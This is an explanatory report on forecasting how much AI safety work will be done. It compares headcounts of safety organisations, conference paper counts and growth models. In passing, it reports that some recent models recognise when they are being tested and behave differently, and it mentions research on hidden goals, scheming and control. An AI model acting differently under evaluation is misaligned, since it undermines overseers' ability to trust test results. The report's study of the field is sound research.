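# Forecasting how much AI safety work will be done, and what determines the total

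## What is being forecast, and why planners need the number

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from criminals using AI models in cyber attacks to humans losing control of a very capable system. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the worry into five technical problems. People who fund, plan or do safety work have to guess how much of it everyone else will do, because the value of one more project depends on what else gets done. The guess needs an end date, which is usually the deadline after which further safety work comes too late to affect the outcome. The natural candidate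 for that deadline is the arrival of AI systems that could do very great harm.

### What counts as AI safety work

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and its builders cannot tell how it works just by reading them. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal signals. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists detecting hidden goals as a use for probes.

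Other researchers test models for dangerous capabilities. Arb Research's listing includes tests of whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it can carry out long and complex tasks on its own. The tests themselves need research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently when they do, which makes a good result hard to trust.

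Training methods are another kind of work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the training process pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) classifies this as safety work, although it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and so easier to sell. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask the model for mild misbehaviour during training. According to Arb Research, the hope is that a model that picks up one bad habit this way will not become more inclined to bad behaviour in general. The last kind of work is policy research, which includes drafting a law that requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and briefing the officials who would enforce it.

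The Singapore Consensus gives a fair idea of who does AI safety work. Its contributors come from AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba), universities (Oxford, Tsinghua), government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its Korean and Japanese counterparts, and non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety. According to the same document, developers now also use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight work. Arb Research explicitly excluded AIs when it put the safety teams of five large AI companies at under 5% of staff each.

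The forecast depends on which work counts as AI safety. The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) includes it, which adds about 500 non-technical workers to about 600 technical ones. The word "meant" in the definition also excludes a good deal of work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide to choosing what to work on, separates direct effort, by people consciously trying to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help solve it while doing something else. Its example is ageing, where general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. Indirect effort may be large in AI as well. Leech, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, points out that an early and often repeated total for AI safety spending, $9.09 million, left out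 everyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons.

A different objection concerns whose harms count. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers, and they call the definitions they gave it their main design decision. Under those definitions, safety covers misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, while discrimination falls under ethics. They argue that this division, which they take from the field itself, treats racial harm as mere bias and therefore less urgent. In their data, safety papers were fewer than ethics papers in 2020 but outnumbered them by 2025, so a forecaster who counts the two together starts from a higher total and finds slower proportional growth.

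### Yearly and cumulative effort, quantity and quality

Safety work is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or several people's part-time work that adds up to the same amount. Yearly effort is the safety work that people and machines do in one year, and cumulative effort is the total they have done up to a given date.

Yearly effort and cumulative effort can differ widely. If a field has 100 FTEs in its first year and doubles every year, its yearly effort in the fourth year is 800 FTEs, and its cumulative effort is 100 + 200 + 400 + 800, or 1,500 FTE-years. If the deadline comes a year earlier, cumulative effort falls to 700 FTE-years, less than half, because most of the work in a fast-growing field happens near the end. A forecast of cumulative effort therefore depends partly on the forecast of the deadline, and an error of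 a year or two in the date can matter more than a sizeable error in this year's headcount.

Neither figure measures quality. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median worker, so a team of ten that hires one such person may at least double its output while its headcount rises by a tenth. The timing of the work matters too. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, when people know which problem needs solving and have better tools. He made an exception for work that increases later labour, suggesting that an early hour spent drawing people into the field could yield a hundred hours of work afterwards. His guesses assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away,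 and both effects shrink if the wait is shorter. In principle, each FTE should be weighted by quality, but the weights are so uncertain that most counts omit them.

### Why the future total matters

An extra person does more good on a problem nobody else will work on than on an otherwise similar one that thousands of researchers are about to start on. According to 80,000 Hours, this is because people take the best opportunities first, leaving poorer ones for each new arrival. The same goes for money. *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026) estimates that doubling a field's funding might make the next project only half as cost-effective.

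Such a comparison depends on the work that others will do as well as the work they are doing now. Ord describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then finds that mainstream AI researchers would have done it anyway. A headcount at the start of that decade would have correctly shown that the problem was neglected, but it would have been of little help to her. 80,000 Hours judges how neglected a problem is mainly by current spending and staff, and concedes that it has no general way to account for problems that will receive much more effort later.

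A low total does not settle whether to add more work either. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns are not enough to make the less crowded problem the better choice. The thousandth researcher on a problem where progress is easy may still achieve more than the first on one where it is hard, and some problems are neglected because nobody knows how to approach them. Planners therefore need to judge how tractable the problem is, as well as forecast how much work will be done on it.

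Funders often have to decide when to give. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, was deciding how much to give to charity. Many employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, share his outlook and might soon be able to sell very valuable shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Kaufman imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000. If the donor splits the gift evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Moving the second $100,000 forward raises this year's income by 9% and lowers next year's by 1%. The early money also helps the charity grow in time to use the later money.

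Kaufman's conclusion depends on his forecast. He allowed that Anthropic might fail, that selling the shares might take years, or that the employees might want to fund other things. The last possibility deserves more attention, because new money would not increase all kinds of safety work equally. One reader replied that donors should expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund plenty of interpretability work but do little to support a halt to AI development. A planner therefore needs the total for her own kind of work, since a figure for the whole field can mislead her.

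### The factors behind yearly effort

A forecaster could extend the past growth of yearly effort with a ruler. To say whether that growth will continue, though, she needs to know what produces it, and it helps to break the total into parts:

**E = min(M × s ÷ c, L) + A**

- E is yearly effort, in FTEs.
- M is the money available: the research budgets of AI companies, the grants of donors and the relevant spending of governments.
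- s is the safety share, here the fraction of that money which its owners spend on safety.
- c is the cost of one researcher for a year, including salary, overheads and computing power.
- L is the supply of able people, meaning those who could do the work well and would take the job.
- A is the safety work that AI systems do, converted into the number of human researchers who would have done the same amount.

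The "min" takes the smaller of two numbers, which are how many researchers the money could pay for and how many exist. In an invented example, M is $4 billion, s is 10% and c is $400,000, so the money would pay for 1,000 researchers. If only 700 able people are available, human effort is limited to 700, and AI systems contributing the equivalent of another 100 bring E to 800. Doubling M would then add nobody that year. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* predicts roughly this for the effective altruism movement, a community of donors and researchers that pays for much AI safety work, with talent as the main bottleneck once the new money arrives.

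The factors affect one another more than the formula suggests. When money grows faster than the supply of people to hire, employers bid up salaries and c rises. Spare money can pay for training, which raises L a few years later, or for computing power on which AI systems do research, so that A depends partly on M. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively favours spending most safety philanthropy on such computing power once AI systems drive AI research, but warns that donors may not be able to turn money into computing power. An AI assistant that makes every human researcher faster also multiplies the first term, whereas the formula only adds the work of AI systems to it. Still, the breakdown requires a forecaster who predicts rapid growth to say which factor will grow and whether another will limit it.

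### Two opposed expectations

People who agree about present numbers still disagree about the future, and much of their disagreement concerns s.

Some people expect safety work to grow by itself, because AI systems will do more damage when they fail as they become more powerful, which gives companies, customers and governments their own reasons to pay for prevention. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, made a similar argument to the research group AI Impacts in 2019. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could threaten human extinction, and, in AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, he presumed that developers would learn from the small failures instead of patching over them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an extremely rough guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working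 against humanity, even with no extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. However, that guess is about the outcome, which could come true either because others do a great deal of safety work or because the problem turns out to need little.

Others, by contrast, expect competition to keep safety work far below what is needed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company will invest in responsible development only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, and safety spending contributes less to speed than other spending does, companies reach that point early, and each company's cuts press its rivals to cut too. The Singapore Consensus judged in 2026 that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts.

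Competition need not have this effect everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists legal liability and the commercial benefits of reliable systems among the things that can change the result. One specialist surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they would fear the backlash.

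The two expectations are also less contradictory than they sound, because one is about the amount of safety work and the other is about the gap between that amount and the amount needed. If an AI company's research budget grows fivefold while the share spent on safety halves, the company spends two and a half times as much on safety as before. A count of its safety researchers would show healthy growth, but the company would still be falling behind if the need for safety work rises in step with the research budget.

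## Counting the safety work done today

A forecast of future safety work starts from an estimate of present work. The available counts differ by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because they measure different things.

### People, papers, money and computing power

A headcount in FTEs measures the labour that goes into safety work. It suits questions about hiring and training. A university considering a safety programme, for example, wants to know how many people the field employs and how many more it could take on. Headcounts tend to miss people who do safety work without a safety job title. Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so many of the numbers are guesses.

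Papers are easier to count, because conferences publish lists of what they accept and every paper has an abstract summarizing it. A researcher choosing a topic can use the count to see which topics are already crowded. However, it leaves out work that companies don't publish and most policy work, which ends up in briefings and draft laws. It also lags behind current work, since researchers do the work for a paper months before the conference.

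Spending includes things that a headcount leaves out, such as equipment and support staff, and it is the natural unit for a donor deciding when to give. But it can rise just because salaries have risen. Computing power matters mainly for safety research that AI systems carry out.

FTEs are the best common unit for forecasting the total, because the formula in the previous section already converts money and the work of AI systems into them. Paper counts are hard to convert into FTEs because the labour per paper is uncertain. Three large conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, which would represent 372 FTEs if each took half a year of one person's labour, or 1,488 if each took two years. Paper counts are therefore more useful for comparing topics and following trends than for estimating the size of the workforce.

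### A headcount of safety organisations

The most detailed public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He searched for safety organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, and also had data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He estimated each organisation's headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". For AI companies, he included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from the research they publish.

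McAleese counts 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations, and about 500 non-technical FTEs, who work on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. His first version of the newer count gave 620 technical FTEs at 68 organisations, but a reader noticed that it listed Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced both with a single row of 30.

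More than half of the 67 technical organisations have five people or fewer. The six largest, led by the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40, account for over a third of the total. If McAleese overlooked a dozen groups of four people, he missed 48 FTEs. A bad guess about one large company could throw off his total by more than that.

Among several readers who objected to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was one who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group. This reader estimated that the group had 18 FTEs, rather than the 10 McAleese had listed. The reader's main objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, while much safety work happens in university groups that do not call themselves that. McAleese agreed, and said his count would miss, for example, a researcher who splits her time between testing language models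 on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods.

The same reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. McAleese asked for the names of any organisations he had overlooked. His technical list has one group in mainland China, at Peking University, whose ten people are less than 2% of his total. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 12% of the safety articles that ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, found for 2019 to 2024. ETO uses a much wider definition of safety, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the reader was right.

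Other errors make the count too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge noted that McAleese had counted 25 people there, though the centre covers many ethics and humanities topics and perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very powerful AI. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess what fraction of each institute worked on safety, but might have guessed too high and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

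The researcher from Cambridge also thought McAleese had treated AI companies inconsistently. McAleese's tables list Google DeepMind and OpenAI among both the technical and the non-technical organisations, list Anthropic only among the technical ones, and omit Elon Musk's xAI. McAleese promised to add more companies to the non-technical list. Other readers thought the numbers for company teams were too small, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated teams that had grown quickly, and that companies may have many employees who work on safety some of the time.

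Another critic noted that McAleese's estimate of how many technical researchers there were in 2016 rose from under 50 in 2022 to over 100 by 2025. The critic suspected that McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, and so estimated that the true current number is one and a half to two times his count. For technical staff, that would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

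McAleese attributed the change to finding more organisations and to simplifying his method by assuming that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. That assumption gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers when it opened in 2010, which he concedes is probably too high. So part of the upward revision comes from the new method, and the critic's correction may be too large. The assumption also makes the count unreliable for the years before 2025. Even the rise from 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025 probably reflects a more thorough search as well as real growth.

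A newer headcount, from Olson's (2026) March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary on a news site, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that press reports put the number of safety staff at around 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI.

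McAleese counts 105 technical and non-technical staff at the same companies, only 25 of them at OpenAI. Replacing his figure with Olson's raises the total for the field from about 1,100 to about 1,370. Hiring between September and March may explain a little of the difference, but the definition of a safety job probably explains more. Mentat notes that Olson's tally doesn't define the term, and the tally could include trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abusive users and harmful content. The gap still shows how much a headcount of the whole field depends on a few companies.

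### Safety papers at the large conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, the most prominent of which are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A dataset released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that these three accepted from 2019 onwards, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as being about AI safety (risks from the most advanced systems), truthfulness, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

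The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

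Two of the three conferences had more safety papers in 2026 than all three had in 2025. Safety papers make up a similar share of the papers at each conference, so adding the missing NeurIPS papers should not change the 8.3% by much.

Four subjects make up almost three quarters of the safety papers. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. Alignment training, meant to make models behave as their developers intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness, the ability of models to withstand inputs designed to fool them, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Another 199 papers are on safeguards, and 164 are on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or voluminous for people to check. Only 55 are on tests for dangerous capabilities, and only 34 are on scheming and deception by AI systems.

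Adversarial robustness was the largest subject among safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Adversarial robustness was an established topic in machine learning before most people worried about advanced AI, so the older papers may have less to do with the risks that now concern safety funders.

Some of the smallest numbers reflect where researchers publish more than how much work they do. The dataset has nine papers on control, meaning methods for preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Redwood Research, a non-profit that McAleese lists under that heading, has about ten staff. The dataset has 26 papers on policy and governance, a field in which McAleese counted hundreds of people. Its compilers acknowledge that much safety work appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and they present their figures as a measure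 of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

They also searched the text of the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A paper counted as linked if an author worked at one of the organisations or if the acknowledgements credited one for its support. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the 2026 figure is also below the 26% for the whole period (about 600 of some 2,300 papers). The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the links, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to between 17% and 18%.

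Most recent safety papers at these conferences therefore come from people whom a headcount like McAleese's would mostly miss, so the reader who complained about missing academics was pointing to a large omission. But the share of labour from outside the safety organisations may differ from the 84% share of papers, because someone outside them may write one safety paper and go back to another subject, while a full-time safety researcher may spend months on work that never reaches a conference. Converting the papers into FTEs would require knowing how much of their time the outside authors spend on safety.

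Company researchers also appear in the dataset more often as contributors than as leaders. Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers, but its researchers contributed to 107. OpenAI researchers contributed to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, received credit in 120 papers, while no other philanthropic funder received credit in more than 10.

The classification has its own weaknesses. The compilers call the border between safety and neighbouring subjects fuzzy, and the language model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts. The compilers did not score papers by their importance for catastrophic risk, because they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it. The total therefore includes papers that have little to do with any realistic danger.

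### The widest count

ETO's count covers far more. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it draws on a database of most of the world's published English-language research. Analysts labelled a sample of articles as safety research or not. ETO then trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on every AI article in the database with an English title or abstract.

In the newest edition, which covers 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author. These are 21% of all safety articles, so the total must be about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years, or roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies some two million AI articles. By this rough estimate, safety articles make up a little under 3% of AI research.

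Much of the count's size comes from ETO's definition of AI safety, which is deliberately broad to cover most of what people might mean by the term. ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes aligning AI systems with human intentions and monitoring them, as well as keeping an image classifier accurate when the pictures are blurred and checking whether a credit-scoring program discriminates by race. ETO warns that someone worried about longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

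ETO's rules, however, make public policy research less likely to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety, because it usually aims to change developers' incentives rather than study how to build safer systems. So even the widest count leaves out much of what McAleese's 500 non-technical workers do. The count also omits unpublished company research and nearly everything published only in Chinese. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the classifier sometimes mislabels articles as safety research.

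Comparing safety article counts from different editions of ETO's research is risky. The first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and the second found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. The second edition attributed 30% of its articles, or about 13,500, to American organisations. The newest edition attributes only 11,829 to them, although the total should have risen, since the new count replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The most likely cause is a change in the data, since ETO says that it has improved its records of where authors work.

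### What a narrow and a broad definition give for the same year

With two other counts of conference papers, we can separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the source. Silva and Oduro, discussed in the previous section, also used a language model and a narrow definition of safety, but they covered ten conferences, including the three in the dataset above. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords at the same three conferences and at those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their keywords covered hate speech, unfairness, factual errors and violent content as well as weapons and cyber attacks.

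| Count | Conferences | What qualifies as safety | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference dataset | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Main subject is risk from the most advanced AI systems | 48 (1.0%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten, including these three | Main subject is misuse, misalignment or loss of control of very capable systems | – | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | The same three and the language conferences | Keywords for a wide range of harms | about 600 (9%) | over 2,000 (about 12%) |

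The two narrow counts give almost the same safety share for 2025, though Silva and Oduro have more papers because they cover more conferences. Different people did the counts, using different language models or at least different instructions, so the agreement is mildly reassuring. It shows that a narrow definition gives stable results, but not that planners should use one.

The broad count for 2025 is at least 1,250 papers higher than the conference dataset's count. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers that year, against 12,249 in the dataset. If 6.1% of those 18,000 met the narrow definition, that would be about 1,100 papers. The extra conferences would then account for around 350 of the difference, and the broader definition for the other 900 or so. Many of these 900 are probably about factual errors or discrimination, the two largest topics in the keyword search. The conference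 dataset would put such papers under truthfulness or under ethics and fairness. A keyword search can also pick up papers that mention a harm only in passing, whereas both narrow counts included only papers mainly about safety.

The definition mattered much more in 2022, when the broad share was nine times the narrow one. By 2025 it was only twice as large. In 2022 researchers were already writing hundreds of papers a year on bias and accuracy, but very few papers at these conferences were about the dangers of advanced systems.

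ETO's 56,000 articles are also about a hundred times the conference dataset's 585 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, but here nearly all of the gap arises because ETO searched some two million articles and the dataset covers about 32,000. The 585 papers are about 1.9% of those accepted in those years, and ETO's share, a little under 3%, is only about one and a half times as high. ETO's broad definition does not produce a higher share, probably because safety research is much rarer among AI articles in general, many of which apply existing methods to medicine or engineering, than at the leading conferences.

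A planner who worries about humans losing control of AI systems should start from one of the narrow counts, while one who worries about discrimination or false information needs a broad one. The starting number and the growth rate have to come from the same count, because the narrow count of papers rose about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025 while the broad count roughly tripled. Applying the narrow count's growth to the broad count's 2,000 papers would predict 31,000 safety papers for 2028, far more than the 18,000 papers on all subjects that those conferences accepted in 2025.

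## Extrapolating past growth

The quickest way to forecast safety work is to assume that it will keep growing as it has so far. This method needs only past counts and a curve fitted to them. The counts are hard to get, because McAleese counted staff only in 2022 and 2025 and had to reconstruct every other year.

### Fitting a growth rate

A headcount that grows by the same percentage every year follows the formula N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t, where N₀ is the starting headcount, g is the yearly growth and t is the number of years. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

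**ln N(t) = ln N₀ + t × ln(1 + g)**

A forecaster can therefore plot the logarithm of each year's headcount, fit a straight line, and calculate g from its slope. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese fitted exponential curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and technical FTEs by 21%. At 21%, the workforce would double about every three and a half years, growing from 604 FTEs in 2025 to about 1,570 in 2030.

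The 21% growth rate is probably too low, because McAleese assumes each organization's staff has stayed constant since it was founded, which inflates the early headcounts. If Anthropic hired ten more safety researchers in 2026, for example, an updated count would add all ten to 2021, the year the company started.

For his 2022 estimate, McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from its founding to its current size. Applying both assumptions to his 2025 list, with Apart Research entered once, gives two very different histories:

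| Assumption about past staff | FTEs in 2015 | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Yearly growth fitted to 2010–2025 | Yearly growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff in every year | 56 | 386 | 604 | 21% | 16% |
| One person at founding, then straight-line growth | 25 | 158 | 604 | 30% | 56% |

A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI then, which fits the second history much better. McAleese pointed out that assuming straight-line growth is also flawed, because some organisations hire quickly and then stop. His list has only three closures, all in 2024, and a search made in 2025 will tend to miss groups that closed long before. Adding them would raise the early headcounts and lower the growth rate. The long-run rate is probably between 21% and 30%. Growth of 30% would produce about 2,240 FTEs by 2030,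 compared with about 1,570 at 21%.

The estimated growth rate also affects whether safety seems to be falling behind. Another reader compared McAleese's 21% with the growth of AI companies and of machine learning papers, and guessed that AI capabilities work was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If safety staff actually grew by 30%, most of that gap disappears.

McAleese found that a straight line fits the growth in non-technical staff well, but he also describes that growth as about 30% a year. A straight line through his non-technical list rises by about 33 FTEs a year, which would take the 500 workers of 2025 to about 670 in 2030, while growth of 30% a year would take them to about 1,860. The straight-line forecast is probably too low, because organisations that opened in 2023 and 2024 alone employ 184 of the people on the list.

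### Testing the 2022 forecast

A trend fitted to old data is easier to trust if it then predicts new data correctly. There is one such test for safety headcounts. McAleese's 2022 model, in which technical staff grew by about 28% a year, predicted 484 FTEs for 2025. That was 22% below his first count of 620 and 20% below the corrected count of 604.

The forecast was good enough for some purposes, such as helping a training programme judge whether the field would have hundreds of technical staff or several thousand. But three years is a short test, and a steady error compounds. The 604 FTEs were 25% more than the model predicted, and the same yearly error over five years would put the count about 45% above the forecast.

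The test is much weaker evidence about whether 28% was the right growth rate, because McAleese also changed his list. His 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, but his 2025 list includes 39 that opened in 2022 or earlier. Some of these opened late in 2022, and he had overlooked others. Suppose the new list included all staff. If the old list included 80% of the staff working at the time, the growth rate was right and the better search explains the whole miss. If it included less than 80%, the field grew more slowly than predicted, even though his count exceeded the forecast.

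McAleese's forecast for organisations raises the same problem. In 2022 he estimated growth of 14% a year, which would have turned 20 organisations into about 30 by 2025. The 2025 list has 67, more than twice the prediction. But if the earlier search found only 20 of 39 organisations, a search of the same quality in 2025 would have found about 34, close to his forecast. To separate growth from better searching, he would have to apply the same search rules to both years.

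### Why papers multiplied faster than staff

The number of safety papers at conferences has grown much faster than the number of technical staff. The three large machine learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, so the number slightly more than doubled each year on average. Over the same six years, technical staff grew by a factor of four and a half if McAleese's organisations always had their present number of staff, or by a factor of about nine if they grew linearly.

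The conferences accepted four and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, which explains part of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025. The rest of the increase came from safety's share of accepted papers, which rose about eighteenfold.

Much of that rise came from researchers outside the safety organisations, whom McAleese's headcount mostly misses. The number of papers with no detectable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder grew from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026.

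The nine papers of 2019 are also a misleading starting point, because safety researchers were publishing elsewhere. *Understanding AI alignment research*, which McAleese cited when discussing his 2022 forecast, found over 400 new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a research website, in 2022. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers that year. If researchers now submit to conferences what they would once have posted online, the paper count rises even if they do no more work.

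The total labour going into safety has therefore probably grown faster than the staff of safety organisations but more slowly than the number of conference papers, which leaves a wide range of possible growth rates.

### Two forecasts from the same two numbers

Even with a single series, the choice of curve matters. Between 2025 and 2026 the safety share of accepted papers rose from 6.1% to 8.3%, a gain of about 2 percentage points, or 36%. A forecaster might add 2 points every year and reach about 16% in 2030, or repeat the 36% growth and reach about 28%. If the conferences accepted 20,000 papers in 2030, the first forecast would mean 3,200 safety papers and the second 5,600.

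The last few years fit the first forecaster's curve better. The share gained 2.7 points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026, which is fairly steady. Its proportional growth fell each year, from a near tripling in 2024 to about 45% in 2025 and 36% in 2026. Still, three yearly changes are weak evidence for either curve, so a forecaster should give both results.

Basing the proportional forecast on a longer period makes it less plausible. If the share kept rising at its average rate since 2019, more than half of all accepted papers would be about safety by 2030. Few people would believe that, because they expect something to slow the growth first.

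### Growth that levels off

Many things that grow quickly at first later slow down and approach a ceiling. The usual model is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

**y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))**

Here K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of early growth, and m is the time when y reaches half of K. The proportional growth rate starts close to r and falls steadily as y rises, reaching half of r at the halfway point and almost zero near the ceiling.

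While y is far below K, the curve is almost the same as the exponential y = K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). This exponential depends on the ceiling K and the halfway date m only through the product K × e^(−rm), and many pairs of values give the same product. Early data therefore fit a low ceiling that the field will reach soon about as well as a high ceiling that it will reach much later.

For example, suppose one forecaster thinks safety's share of accepted papers will level off at 15% and another thinks it will level off at 50%. Each can draw a logistic curve through the actual shares of 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. The two curves give 5.4% and 4.8% for 2025, a difference of about 65 papers, but 14.5% and 35% for 2030. The actual share in 2025 was 6.1%. This is slightly closer to the first curve, but it is further from either curve than the curves are from each other, so the data cannot show which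 forecaster is right.

One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that growth in McAleese's headcount was already slowing, as in an S-curve. McAleese replied that he had made the count in September, before some of that year's new organisations existed. Staff numbers did fall from 136 FTEs at organisations that opened in 2023 to 83 for 2024 and 24 for 2025. But the UK's AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of the 136, and without it 2023 and 2024 are almost level. McAleese's method would also show a slowdown where there was none, because it records growth only when an organisation opens, and the newest organisations have had little time to hire.

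To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster has to look outside the series, at how much money donors, companies and governments might provide and how many people could do the work. Past cases of rapid growth in other fields can also help.

### US biodefence after 2001

The US federal government greatly increased its spending on defence against biological weapons after someone posted anthrax spores to American news offices and senators in autumn 2001. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation added up this spending across 11 departments and agencies in *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, and extended the series in *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013) covers a longer period, but only for civilian biodefence. The table leaves out Project BioShield,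 a programme for buying vaccines and drugs, because Congress funded it in a few large lump sums.

| Fiscal year | All biodefence ($ billion) | Civilian biodefence only ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.33 | – |
| 2002 | 4.97 | – |
| 2003 | 5.60 | – |
| 2004 | 6.32 | – |
| 2006 | 6.72 | 5.84 |
| 2008 | 6.46 (estimate) | 5.46 |
| 2010 | – | 5.65 |
| 2012 | – | 5.56 |
| 2013 | – | 5.86 (estimate) |

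Spending nearly quadrupled in one year, grew more slowly for the next few years and then stayed roughly flat. A forecaster in 2004 who fitted an exponential to the previous three years would have found growth of 68% a year and predicted about $51 billion for 2008, about eight times what the government spent.

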